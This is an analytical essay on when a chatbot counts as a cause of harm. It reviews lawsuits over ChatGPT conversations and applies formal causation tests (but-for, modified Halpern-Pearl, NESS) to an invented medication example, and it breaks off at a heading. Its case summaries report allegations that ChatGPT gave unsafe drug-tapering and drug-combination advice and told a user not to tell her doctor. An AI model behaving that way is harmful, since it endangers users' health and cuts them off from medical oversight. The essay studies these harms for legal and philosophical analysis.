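# When a Chatbot Counts as the Cause of Harm: Causal Responsibility Among Users, AI Systems, Developers and Third Parties

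## Who and what contributes to a harm after a chatbot conversation

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue any text they receive. People use them for homework, recipes, company and health advice. Some of these people later come to harm, and they or their families say the chatbot caused it.

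Several people can contribute to a harm that follows a chatbot conversation, so "the chatbot caused it" can be true on one reading and false on another. The user reads the chatbot's replies and chooses what to do. The developer designs the system, decides how much to test it and releases it. A doctor, parent or pharmacist may have a chance to intervene and not take it. On Character.AI, where people create characters for chatbots to play, the character's creator also shapes the conversation. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for roleplay, found that these users disagree about whom to hold responsible for the output.

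### Four questions about cause

Someone who asks whether a chatbot caused a harm may have any of these questions in mind:

- General causation: does this kind of exposure tend to produce this kind of harm? Example: "Replies that play down the risk of stopping a medicine make more patients stop and fall ill."
- Actual causation: did this particular event cause that one? Example: "The reply he read on Monday caused his collapse on Friday."
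- Causal selection: which of the outcome's many causes do people pick out as "the" cause? Example: "The newspaper blames the chatbot and leaves out the pharmacist."
- Moral or legal responsibility: who deserves blame or owes compensation? Example: "The developer should pay for his treatment."

Philosophers have long distinguished general from actual causation. The computer scientist Halpern (2015) illustrates the distinction with smoking in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is general, whereas the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year is about actual causation. Someone can accept the general claim and still doubt the one about David, whose cancer might have come from radon in his cellar. Nor does a single case establish a general claim, since one chatbot reply could cause harm through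 a freak misreading even though replies of that kind are usually safe. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) addresses the general question by proposing a framework for analysing how chatbots that serve as friends or romantic partners might harm people. Even a complete account of this kind would not settle what happened to a particular user.

Halpern's other example of actual causation is that a car's faulty brakes caused an accident, "not the pouring rain or the driver's drunkenness". The example is slightly awkward because in most versions of the story, the rain and the drunkenness were causes too. Someone who blames only the brakes has judged what contributed and then chosen what to mention. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, treat that choice as a separate problem that arises even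 before anyone has to prove anything. They discuss two American teenagers who died by suicide after forming intense attachments to chatbots. The families blame the chatbots, but Carro and Lagnado point out that one could also consider parental oversight and the authorities' role in protecting minors.

Whoever people pick out as the cause is not necessarily to blame. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues adopt what they call a minimal account of moral responsibility, under which a person is responsible for a harm that arises from what they did or made if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk. A developer might therefore be the cause that everyone mentions and still be blameless, if nobody could have foreseen the harm. The law adds conditions of doctrine and policy, but it still requires causation. Carro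 and Lagnado note that a defendant is liable only if the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. A claim will therefore usually fail without actual causation, but establishing causation is not enough for it to succeed.

### Three kinds of case

OpenAI alone faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death lawsuits by September 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The events behind such suits differ considerably in causal structure, so it helps to sort them by what happened between the conversation and the harm.

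In the most straightforward cases, the user follows a chatbot's bad advice. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) describes the case of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy who had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. She had trouble with her memory and speech, learned that she was about to lose her job, and feared that these problems would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her lower the dose. Her family alleges that it drew up a schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days, later sped up the reductions, described her symptoms as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor. The logs contain at least 158 questions from her about tapering, and most of the replies did not direct her to a doctor. The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything*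 (2026) reports that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025.

Wan died in February 2026, and the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. People who take their medicine as prescribed also die this way, so showing that reducing it can cause such deaths (general causation) would not show that it caused hers (actual causation). The same distinction applies to David the smoker. Her family claims that the reduction contributed to her death, which allows for other causes.

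How much the user contributes varies from case to case. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide can take its place. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself, so the plan to live on bromide was largely his own. After three months of eating sodium bromide instead of table salt, he was hallucinating, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

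A conversation that precedes self-harm may contain no false statements. Families object instead to how the exchanges developed and how the company designed the product. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, says he believes ChatGPT led his son to think that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Suicide has several causes, and some of them are usually present before the first message. A person may also turn to a chatbot because he is already in distress, in which case the fact that his death followed the conversation is weak evidence that the conversation caused it. His earlier distress is equally weak evidence that the conversation made no difference, since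 someone in distress may be more open to influence.

When a user harms someone else after a chatbot conversation, the user's deliberate act comes between the conversation and the injury, and the injured person took no part in the conversation or the decision to act. Voinea and colleagues mention a man who set out to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after his AI companion encouraged the plan. A company can also be accused of contributing to harm by failing to act. Teachers, students and a principal who were at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, during a mass shooting in February 2026 have sued OpenAI. They claim that the company could have prevented the attack by telling the police about the suspect's messages to ChatGPT (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*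 (Bond, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims. If this allegation is true, people at the company contributed to the harm through how they handled the messages afterwards, regardless of what ChatGPT replied.

### Books, search engines, human advisers

People came to harm after reading things long before computers existed. Voinea and colleagues cite Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*; after it was published in 1774, observers reported more suicides among young men. They compare chatbots with novels and video games, and several of the differences they find are relevant to causation.

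One difference is that a chatbot replies to the individual user. Every reader of *Werther* had the same text, so one can at least ask how it affected readers in general. A long chatbot conversation has only one reader, whose own messages help cause the replies. A search engine falls somewhere in between, because it selects results to suit the query but mostly links to pages that other people wrote and anyone can read. (This contrast is fading, as search engines now often place a generated answer above the links.) A human adviser is the closest comparison in this respect, because she also answers the individual. But a doctor, for example, is a person who can be blamed in her own right, and her mistakes affect her own patients, whereas a flaw in one version of a chatbot can appear in conversations with millions of people.

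Chance also contributes, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two people who type the same question may therefore get different answers, one safe and one dangerous. This complicates any claim about what would have happened otherwise, because the same system might have given the right advice in reply to the same question. Doctors are inconsistent too, but researchers can give a stored copy of a model the same case a thousand times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, and count the errors, which they can't do with a doctor.

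Testing what a chatbot would have answered requires that the same version still exists, and the maker can change a chatbot after release. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* covers a suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose. They allege that ChatGPT had advised him to combine drugs without warning him of the risk. OpenAI responded that he had used "an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that, after the parents sued, the company announced updates to help ChatGPT recognise risks that build up over time. When Illingworth put the salt question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the bromide error,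 but this is poor evidence of what an older version would have answered.

Because a chatbot's maker can change it after release, the maker's decision to leave it unchanged is also a possible cause of harm. Voinea and colleagues base their main argument on this power to make changes. A novelist controls every word of a book before publication but almost nothing afterwards. A chatbot company controls far less of the wording, but it can monitor how people use the product and change it within days, so they hold the company morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms. The argument depends on how well this monitoring works, and they concede that current methods struggle with sarcasm, idiom and context.

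### A causal model and a running example

Philosophers and computer scientists use structural causal models to distinguish between so many contributors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the wider field of causal modelling to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe a structural causal model as specifying which events occur and how certain events depend on others. Each event gets a variable, which here is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each variable that depends on others has an equation that determines its value from theirs.

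In Halpern's forest fire example, L = 1 if lightning strikes, MD = 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF = 1 if the forest burns. If it takes both to start the fire, the equation for FF gives 1 when L and MD are both 1, and 0 otherwise. To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace the equation for MD with MD = 0, keep everything else the same and solve again, which gives FF = 0. This replacement is called an intervention. The equations run in one direction only, so an intervention that sets FF = 0 does not change whether lightning strikes.

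Halpern only uses models without loops, in which a variable never affects anything that affects it. A conversation looks like a loop because the user's messages shape the replies and the replies shape the user's next messages. Giving every message its own variable removes the loop, so the first question affects the first reply, which affects the second question. A model of Wan's conversations would therefore need an enormous number of variables.

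Someone also has to decide what to include in the model, because the pharmacist can't count as a cause in a model that leaves the pharmacist out. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Judea Pearl acknowledge that an event may count as a cause in one model but not in a closely related one. They regard this as an advantage because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model better represents the world, a kind of dispute that is common in legal arguments.

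The running example is invented and deliberately simple. A developer releases a chatbot without testing its medical advice. A man asks the chatbot about a prescribed medicine he is taking, and it wrongly replies that he can stop. He stops, a pharmacist who should have noticed does not check, and the man is harmed. If the chatbot had not reassured him, he would have found the same false advice elsewhere and acted on it.

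| Variable | What the value 1 means | Actual value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | The developer releases the chatbot without testing its medical advice | 1 |
| A | The chatbot wrongly tells the user that he may stop the medicine | 1 |
| U | The user stops | 1 |
| T | The pharmacist does not check | 1 |
| I | The user would look elsewhere if the chatbot did not reassure him | 1 |
| S | The user finds the same false advice elsewhere | 0 |
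| H | The user comes to harm | 1 |

D and T stand for things that people failed to do, which the model treats like any other event. The variable I is 1 because the user was inclined to look elsewhere for advice, although he never did. S is 0 because the chatbot's answer satisfied him, so he did not need the false advice available elsewhere. Whether the chatbot's reply still counts as a cause, given this second source, depends on the equations and the test applied to them.

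The table simplifies real cases. The single variable A represents what might be months of messages, and each variable is either yes or no, so the table can't represent a chatbot that gives the bad reply one time in twenty. The values are also given, whereas the parties to a lawsuit would argue over most of them. The value of I would probably be the hardest to establish, since it concerns a search that the user never made.

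## Tests for whether the chatbot was a cause at all

To test whether the wrong reply caused the man's harm, we need equations for the variables in the running example:

- A = D. The chatbot gives the wrong reply if the developer releases it untested.
- S = I and not A. The user finds the false advice elsewhere if he is inclined to look and the chatbot has not reassured him.
- U = A or S. He stops the medicine if either source tells him he may.
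- H = U and T. He comes to harm if he stops and the pharmacist does not check.

D, I and T are set outside the model, and all three are 1. The equations are crude, because an untested chatbot may well answer correctly and a tested one may not, but they are enough to show where the standard tests disagree.

### The but-for test

An event passes the but-for test if the harm would not have happened without it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, trace the idea at least to David Hume in 1748. Tort law, under which injured people claim compensation, probably relies on this test more than on any other, in their view.

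To apply it to the wrong reply, we set A = 0 and solve the equations again. I is still 1, so S becomes 1: the man looks elsewhere and finds the same false advice. He stops, the pharmacist does not check, and H is still 1. The wrong reply is therefore not a but-for cause. The untested release is not one either, since setting D = 0 only makes A = 0, which leaves H at 1. The man's stopping and the pharmacist's lapse both pass the test, because H is 1 only if U and T are both 1. Under this test, then, the patient and the pharmacist are causes, but the company is not, because of advice elsewhere that the man never read. If he had been less inclined to look around (I = 0), the same reply would have been a but-for cause.

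Philosophers call this structure preemption. In their usual example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown, but almost everyone would say that Suzy broke it.

The man was no worse off for having used the chatbot, and that may matter a good deal to what anyone owes him. But it doesn't explain how he came to stop, so it doesn't justify the but-for verdict. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a story in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack killed him, even though he would have died without it.

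The but-for test also fails when two sufficient causes operate together, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the man asks two chatbots on the same evening, both tell him he may stop, and either answer would have been enough. If we remove one answer, he still stops because of the other, so neither is a but-for cause. Each company could then argue that the other's product would have led him to stop anyway.

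### Holding the other source fixed

The modified HP definition, which Halpern published in 2015, keeps the but-for test but lets us hold some facts as they were while we apply it. Let X be the candidate cause (one variable or several), x its actual value and φ the outcome. M is the model, and the context u is whatever fixes the outside values, here those of D, I and T. The notation (M, u) ⊨ means "it is true in this model and context that". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

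- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2(aᵐ): There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and some other value x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If we change X to x′ and hold W at its actual values, the outcome does not happen.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. If W is empty, AC2(aᵐ) is the but-for test, so any individual event that passes the but-for test is also a cause under the modified HP definition.

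In the rock-throwing case, a model that contains only the two throws and the bottle gives both children's throws the same role. Halpern therefore adds a variable for each rock, which records whether it hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. Suzy's rock hit first, so Billy's did not hit. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, and holding any actual fact fixed would not change this, so his throw is not a cause.

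In the medical example, S plays the same role as Billy's rock. The man did not actually find the advice elsewhere, so we may hold S at 0. With A = 0 and S = 0, the man does not stop and H = 0, so the wrong reply is a cause. Holding the same W fixed, we find that the untested release is also a cause. U and T already passed the but-for test. The man's inclination to look elsewhere is not a cause, because setting I = 0 leaves the chatbot's reply in place, and he still stops whatever else we hold fixed.

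The situation we have just imagined is strange, because the man has had no reassurance and is inclined to look for some, yet he doesn't find the false advice that is there to find. Halpern justifies using it on the grounds that when we explain why Suzy broke the bottle, we point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit and Billy's did not. Holding S at 0 likewise isolates the route by which the false advice actually reached the man, and we don't have to believe that events would have gone that way. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) describes such a cause as "contingent on" the facts held fixed. A careful report on the man's case would say that the reply caused the harm, given that he did not get the advice elsewhere.

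### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal scholars have a different remedy, the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set). An event is a cause under this test if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. The event still counts as a cause if there was another sufficient set. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, credits Hart and Honoré with the original idea and Wright with working it out in detail. In the case of the two chatbots, each reply was enough to make the man stop, so each is a cause of his stopping. Under the modified HP definition, only the two replies together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause".

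The difficulty is deciding what counts as "sufficient". In Halpern's variant of a case from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Pamela's death, which would make the poisoning a cause. Wright answers that the sufficient set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that the set is sufficient without this condition, since Pamela dies either way. He also asks where to stop adding conditions, since some people might be immune to the poison, or someone might have given Pamela an antidote.

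Halpern had already proposed a formal definition in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), under which a set of events is sufficient if imposing them on the model makes the outcome true. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) argues that this definition misses some obvious causes. He instead treats each equation as a causal law, finds the direct causes of each event, and links them into chains. The man's stopping and the pharmacist's lapse are together sufficient for the harm, but neither is sufficient alone, so both are direct causes. The wrong reply is sufficient for the stopping, and the untested release is sufficient for the wrong reply, so both belong to the chain. The man's inclination to look elsewhere is not part of the chain because it led to nothing.

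| Event | But-for test | Modified HP definition | NESS test (as Beckers formalises it) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untested release (D = 1) | No | Cause | Cause |
| Wrong reply (A = 1) | No | Cause | Cause |
| Man stops (U = 1) | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Pharmacist does not check (T = 1) | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Inclination to look elsewhere (I = 1) | No | No | No |

The modified HP definition and the NESS test agree on four causes. Why people single out one of them is a separate, psychological question. The two tests give different answers if the chatbot behaves well. Suppose it correctly declines to reassure the man (A = 0), and he then finds the false advice elsewhere and comes to harm. He would not have searched unless he was inclined to look and the chatbot had not reassured him, so under the NESS test the chatbot's correct behaviour is a cause of the harm. The developer's testing,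 one step further back, is also a cause. Beckers points out the same problem in the rock-throwing example. If Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, her not throwing counts as a cause, which Beckers calls "unacceptable".

His repair counts a NESS cause as a cause only if some alternative to it would not have led to the outcome by the same route or part of that route. Had the chatbot reassured the man, he would have stopped without searching first. This route is part of the one through the search, so the correct reply no longer counts as a cause. The wrong reply still does, because the correct one would have led to harm only through the search. The modified HP definition gives the same results. Refusals do send people elsewhere, so a test that counts a correct refusal as a cause of the harm that follows would be useless for judging chatbots.

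### Safeguards that failed or were missing

Two of the four causes are omissions, because the developer did not test and the pharmacist did not check. The model treats omissions like other events, so the definitions apply to them unchanged, though some people doubt that an absence can cause anything. Beckers and colleagues give the example of an omission in which someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't.

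This lets in too many omissions. Halpern considers a patient, also called Billy, whom Tuesday's doctor failed to treat. If that failure can be a cause, he asks, what about the other 99 doctors who did not treat him either? Similarly, the man's sister could have rung him and talked him out of stopping, so if the model included a variable for whether she rang, her not ringing would pass the but-for test. We leave her out because nobody expected her to ring, whereas checking prescriptions is a pharmacist's job. This restriction comes from our expectations, or normality, which the equations do not represent.

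A missing safeguard is a cause only if the safeguard would have worked. Suppose someone in distress writes to a chatbot, and it does not refer them to a crisis line. The omission may be one of the causes of what follows if a referral would have led them to get help that made a difference. If they would have ignored the referral, it would have changed nothing, so the omission is not a cause, even if it was a serious fault in the product.

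When several safeguards fail, whether each failure is a but-for cause depends on whether each safeguard could have prevented the harm alone. Suppose the medical chatbot had a second safeguard, an automatic warning that it should have shown but did not, and let R = 1 represent the missing warning. If either the warning or the pharmacist could have prevented the harm alone, the equation is H = U and T and R. Both failures are then but-for causes, so the company can't excuse itself by pointing to the pharmacist. But some safeguards work only in combination. Suppose a filter must flag a message before an employee reads it, but the filter missed the message and no employee was on duty. Fixing either failure alone would not have prevented the harm, so neither is a but-for cause, and a company could truthfully say so about each. Under the modified HP definition, the two failures together are a cause,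 while under the NESS test each one is a cause.

Halpern later suggested treating any part of a cause as a cause. This would give the expected answer for the two chatbots and the two failed safeguards, but it would also count actions that some people might not call causes. In one of his examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The assassin's decision and the bodyguard's action together form a cause of the survival, so the bodyguard's action counts as a cause. Halpern finds this "not so unreasonable", though he allows that intuitions differ. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist's routine check would be a cause of a patient's good health even if the patient never thought of stopping his medicine.

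### Conversations with many turns

A real conversation may run to thousands of messages, and the model gives each one its own variable: M₁ for the user's first message, A₁ for the reply, M₂ for the user's next message, and so on. The equation for the second reply is A₂ = f(M₁, A₁, M₂, E₂), where E₂ is the randomness in the chatbot's choice of words. The user's third message, M₃, depends in turn on A₂, so changing one early reply can change every message after it.

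Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build models of this kind for several agents who act repeatedly and see only part of the situation. Each agent has an "information state", which summarises the information it acts on; for a chatbot this would be roughly the conversation so far. To work out what would have happened after a different action, they change that action and rerun the equations with the same chance inputs. But different sets of equations can fit the same probabilities and still give different answers about what would have happened on a particular occasion. For example, someone might know that a chatbot answers a question safely nineteen times in twenty and still not know whether a particular user would have got the safe answer if he had phrased the question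 differently.

They also argue that holding facts fixed can mislead when people respond to one another. In a second version of the coffee story, the assassin adds poison only because he has seen the bodyguard add the antidote. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the modified HP definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. A chatbot could produce the same pattern by telling a user to keep a rescue medicine at hand. He feels safe enough to take a risk he would otherwise have avoided, and the medicine saves him. It would be odd to credit the chatbot with saving him.

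Halpern's solution is to exclude imagined situations that are much less normal than what happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this is not always enough, and they propose a definition that accounts for the information on which each agent acted. They tested the older definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. In one version with twelve actions per game, most games had at least two actions that violated their information requirement under the modified HP definition, and at least three under the but-for test. Correcting the violations of this and a second requirement changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the method of calculation. A card game is very different from a conversation about medicine, but the result suggests that the problem also arises outside philosophers' examples about assassins. In a chatbot conversation,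 changing an earlier reply while holding later messages fixed can produce a dialogue that makes no sense, such as one in which the user thanks the chatbot for a schedule it never gave him.

We have to decide which candidate cause to test. It could be one reply, the pattern of replies or the release of the system, and the result can differ for each.

Suppose the chatbot reassures the man ten times over several weeks, and any four reassurances would have been enough to make him stop. Ignore other sources, and assume that changing one reply would not have changed the rest. No single reply is then a but-for cause, because the other nine would still have been enough. Under the modified HP definition, any seven replies together are a cause, because changing seven leaves only three, whereas changing six leaves four and he still stops. If we add a variable for whether the chatbot reassured him at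 least four times, that pattern is a but-for cause by itself. So if a family objects to how months of exchanges developed, showing that any one message could have been different without changing the outcome does not answer their objection.

The release of the system can be a but-for cause of the death even when the fatal reply is not. Suppose the man has no other source, but if the chatbot had not reassured him the first time, he would have asked again and received the wrong answer then. The first reply is not a but-for cause, because the second would have had the same effect. But if the developer had withheld the untested system, the man would have received neither reply. A company that defends one reply by showing that its chatbot would soon have repeated it is therefore giving evidence against the product as a whole.

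Some researchers think that models with a variable for every event are unsuitable for long sequences. Fatemi and Gowda (2024), in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, note that even an Atari game has nearly 30,000 variables at each time step. They define causes through probabilities that change over time. The "grit" of an outcome is the lowest probability that later actions could give it. Roughly, an earlier event is a cause if it raises the expected grit and the grit does not fall back to its old level before the outcome occurs. The features that changed in the earlier event must also contribute to the rise and outweigh any other features that lowered the grit.

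This avoids imagining a different past, but it fits chatbots poorly. Fatemi and Gowda require an event to be short compared with the pace of change around it, which rules out a pattern of replies over several months. The choice of available actions matters even more. If continuing the medicine counts as one of the man's available actions, the lowest probability of harm after the bad reply is the probability he would face if he ignored it. The reply would then not raise the grit at all, and no advice that a person remains free to reject could ever be a cause. Avoiding this result would require treating the man's response as part of how the system behaves, which would settle much of the dispute about his choice in advance.

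### What we compare the reply with

Whether the reply caused the harm can depend on what we compare it with, such as no chatbot at all, a refusal to discuss medicines, or a clear explanation of why stopping is dangerous. In the running example, the man looks elsewhere if he gets anything other than reassurance. Suppose instead that a clear explanation would have convinced him to keep taking the medicine. The wrong reply is then a but-for cause compared with the explanation, but not compared with no chatbot or a refusal, because in both of those cases he still finds the false advice.

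Beckers and colleagues build this comparison into their definition. They ask whether one event *rather than* another caused one outcome *rather than* another, a form that they also use in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). Each outcome O has a utility u(O) between 0 and 1, which says how good it is for the person, and there is a default utility d, which says how well off we take the person to be entitled or expected to be. An event X = x harms someone if there is an alternative x′ such that:

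- H1: u(O = o) < d. The actual outcome o is worse than the default.
- H2: X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than some better outcome O = o′. "Causes" has the meaning of the modified HP definition, so we may hold other facts fixed.

It *strictly* harms the person if a further condition holds:

- H3: u(O = o) ≤ u(O = o″), where o″ is what would have happened under x′ with nothing else held fixed. The alternative would not have turned out even worse.

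Their main example is a self-driving car that meets a stationary car on a highway. Its designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, and the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, Bob, less severely than a collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved and avoided both the car and the fence. If we add this option and assume he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about Bob's reflexes, but it does not settle who is right.

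The dispute about a chatbot would probably take the same form. Suppose the chatbot wrongly advised the man to taper a medicine too fast, which left him moderately ill (utility 0.5). If it had refused to answer, he would have followed advice elsewhere to stop at once, which would have left him severely ill (utility 0). The default is being well (utility 1). If the chatbot's only alternative was to refuse, its reply harmed him but did not strictly harm him, because a refusal would have led to a worse outcome. If it could have given an explanation that kept him on the medicine, its reply strictly harmed him. The company therefore has a reason to argue that the chatbot could only advise or refuse, and the family has a reason to argue that it could also have given such an explanation.

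Whether a third option existed is a question of fact, but it can't always be settled. Beckers and colleagues discuss a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from a fast river. If no gentler rescue was possible, the rescuer did not harm her. If one was, the verdict depends on the default, and they consider it quite defensible to count survival in any condition as good enough. A chatbot's developer could likewise claim that no system can answer millions of medical questions without some errors. Even if that is true, it might be a poor defence of a particular reply, because the system may easily have been able to answer that one question about one medicine correctly.

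The choice of default matters most for omissions. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed him, because Robin had no claim to them. If Batman had bought him clubs every season for years, it would sound right to call the omission a harm. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who relies on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects one. If a company presents its chatbot as a source of health advice or emotional support, it is hard for the company to maintain that a chatbot that didn't refer a distressed person to help merely failed to benefit them, as a crossword app would. Beckers and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the default, and regard it as an advantage that disagreements about it become explicit.

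Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), object to this definition because an action can be an actual cause of someone falling below the default without being what we would call a harm. They compare what was done with a default *action*, such as following clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues answer with a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who then has a very rare and severe allergic reaction. The doctor took the default action, so there was no harm under the default-action account, although the drug plainly made the patient worse. I find this answer persuasive about what the word "harm" means.

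 A chatbot could likewise follow good medical guidance, set off a rare reaction and harm the user, without anyone having done wrong.

### Disputes about models and definitions

The verdicts above depend on which variables the model contains. If we remove S from the running example and write U = A or I, the equations predict the same behaviour, because the man still stops if the chatbot reassures him or he is inclined to look elsewhere. But we can no longer hold the search fixed, so the wrong reply is not a cause by itself under the modified HP definition. It is now part of a joint cause with the man's inclination to look elsewhere, which was not a cause of any kind before.

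Halpern describes a similar shift in his forest fire example. When lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start the fire, neither is a cause alone. If we add variables for whether the fire started from the lightning only, the match only or both, each becomes a cause. If we add only the "match only" variable, the lightning becomes a cause and the match does not. He considers this reasonable because the variables reflect which details of the mechanism we care about. A sceptic could object that parties to a lawsuit will choose the details that help their case.

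Halpern and Hitchcock answer that only part of the model is open to choice. Once someone has picked the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and an experiment could in principle check them. They concede that the choice of variables is partly subjective, which makes judgments of actual causation partly subjective too. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes must be able to justify the model, and the opposing lawyer must know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) recommends that every causal model come with a clear rationale and, ideally, peer review. In the man's case, leaving out S would be hard to justify, because the dispute is over whether he found the advice elsewhere. Still, Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) repeats that building a good model is more of an art than a science.

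People who agree on the model may still disagree on the definition. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, constructs twelve definitions by combining six meanings of "sufficient" with two of "necessary". Nothing can satisfy one of the twelve, and several of the others are equivalent, which leaves six distinct definitions. One of these is the modified HP definition. Beckers prefers another, under which a cause must be part of a set that is sufficient along a particular network of events, while some alternative to the cause would not be sufficient along any part of that network. His preferred definition gives the same four causes in the running example. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) argues that two later definitions by Andreas and Guenther are equivalent.

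No proof is likely to settle which definition of causation is right. Halpern writes that he knows "no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the 'right' one", and that one can show at most that a definition is useful. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) says that researchers can use only examples to show that a definition fits our intuitions, if they can show it at all. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) lets users of its definition choose which facts may be held fixed. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that some philosophers have given up looking for a single definition.

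When a wrong reply preempts another source of the same advice, the modified HP definition, the NESS test and Beckers's preferred definition all count the reply as a cause, but the but-for test does not. These three definitions diverge when several sufficient causes operate at once, as with two chatbots or a long run of reassurances. In those cases, anyone who says that one reply did or did not cause the harm should also say which definition they are using. Long conversations are also hard to analyse computationally. Halpern proves that checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large model. In the running example, testing the wrong reply involves only 32 sets of other variables that could be held fixed, but each additional variable doubles that number. Anyone who analyses months of messages will first have to group them into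 a few variables, and much of the argument will be about how to group them.

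## Why people single out one cause

Four events count as causes of the man's harm under the modified HP definition, and a larger model would include others, such as the doctor's decision to prescribe the medicine. Someone telling a friend about the case would probably name only one or two. John Stuart Mill thought singling out one condition as the cause had no philosophical justification, because he took the real cause to be all the conditions together. David Lewis didn't try to explain how people choose among causes, writing that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination".

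Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) quote both philosophers in *Cause and Norm* and disagree with them. A causal model already shows what would have happened under any change, so a complete list of contributors adds little to it. People still need a way to decide which changes are worth thinking about. A student who fails a test would have passed if she had drunk less the night before or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but only the first possibility is useful for her to consider. On this view, calling something "the" cause marks it as a good place to intervene.

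They propose that people find these places by looking for what was abnormal, meaning something that broke either a statistical norm (what usually happens) or a prescriptive norm (what ought to happen). When something abnormal occurs, we imagine something more normal in its place. If the outcome would not have happened then, we call the abnormal event the cause. We seldom imagine an abnormal event in place of a normal one, so we may not notice that the outcome depended on the normal event too.

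### Experiments on broken rules

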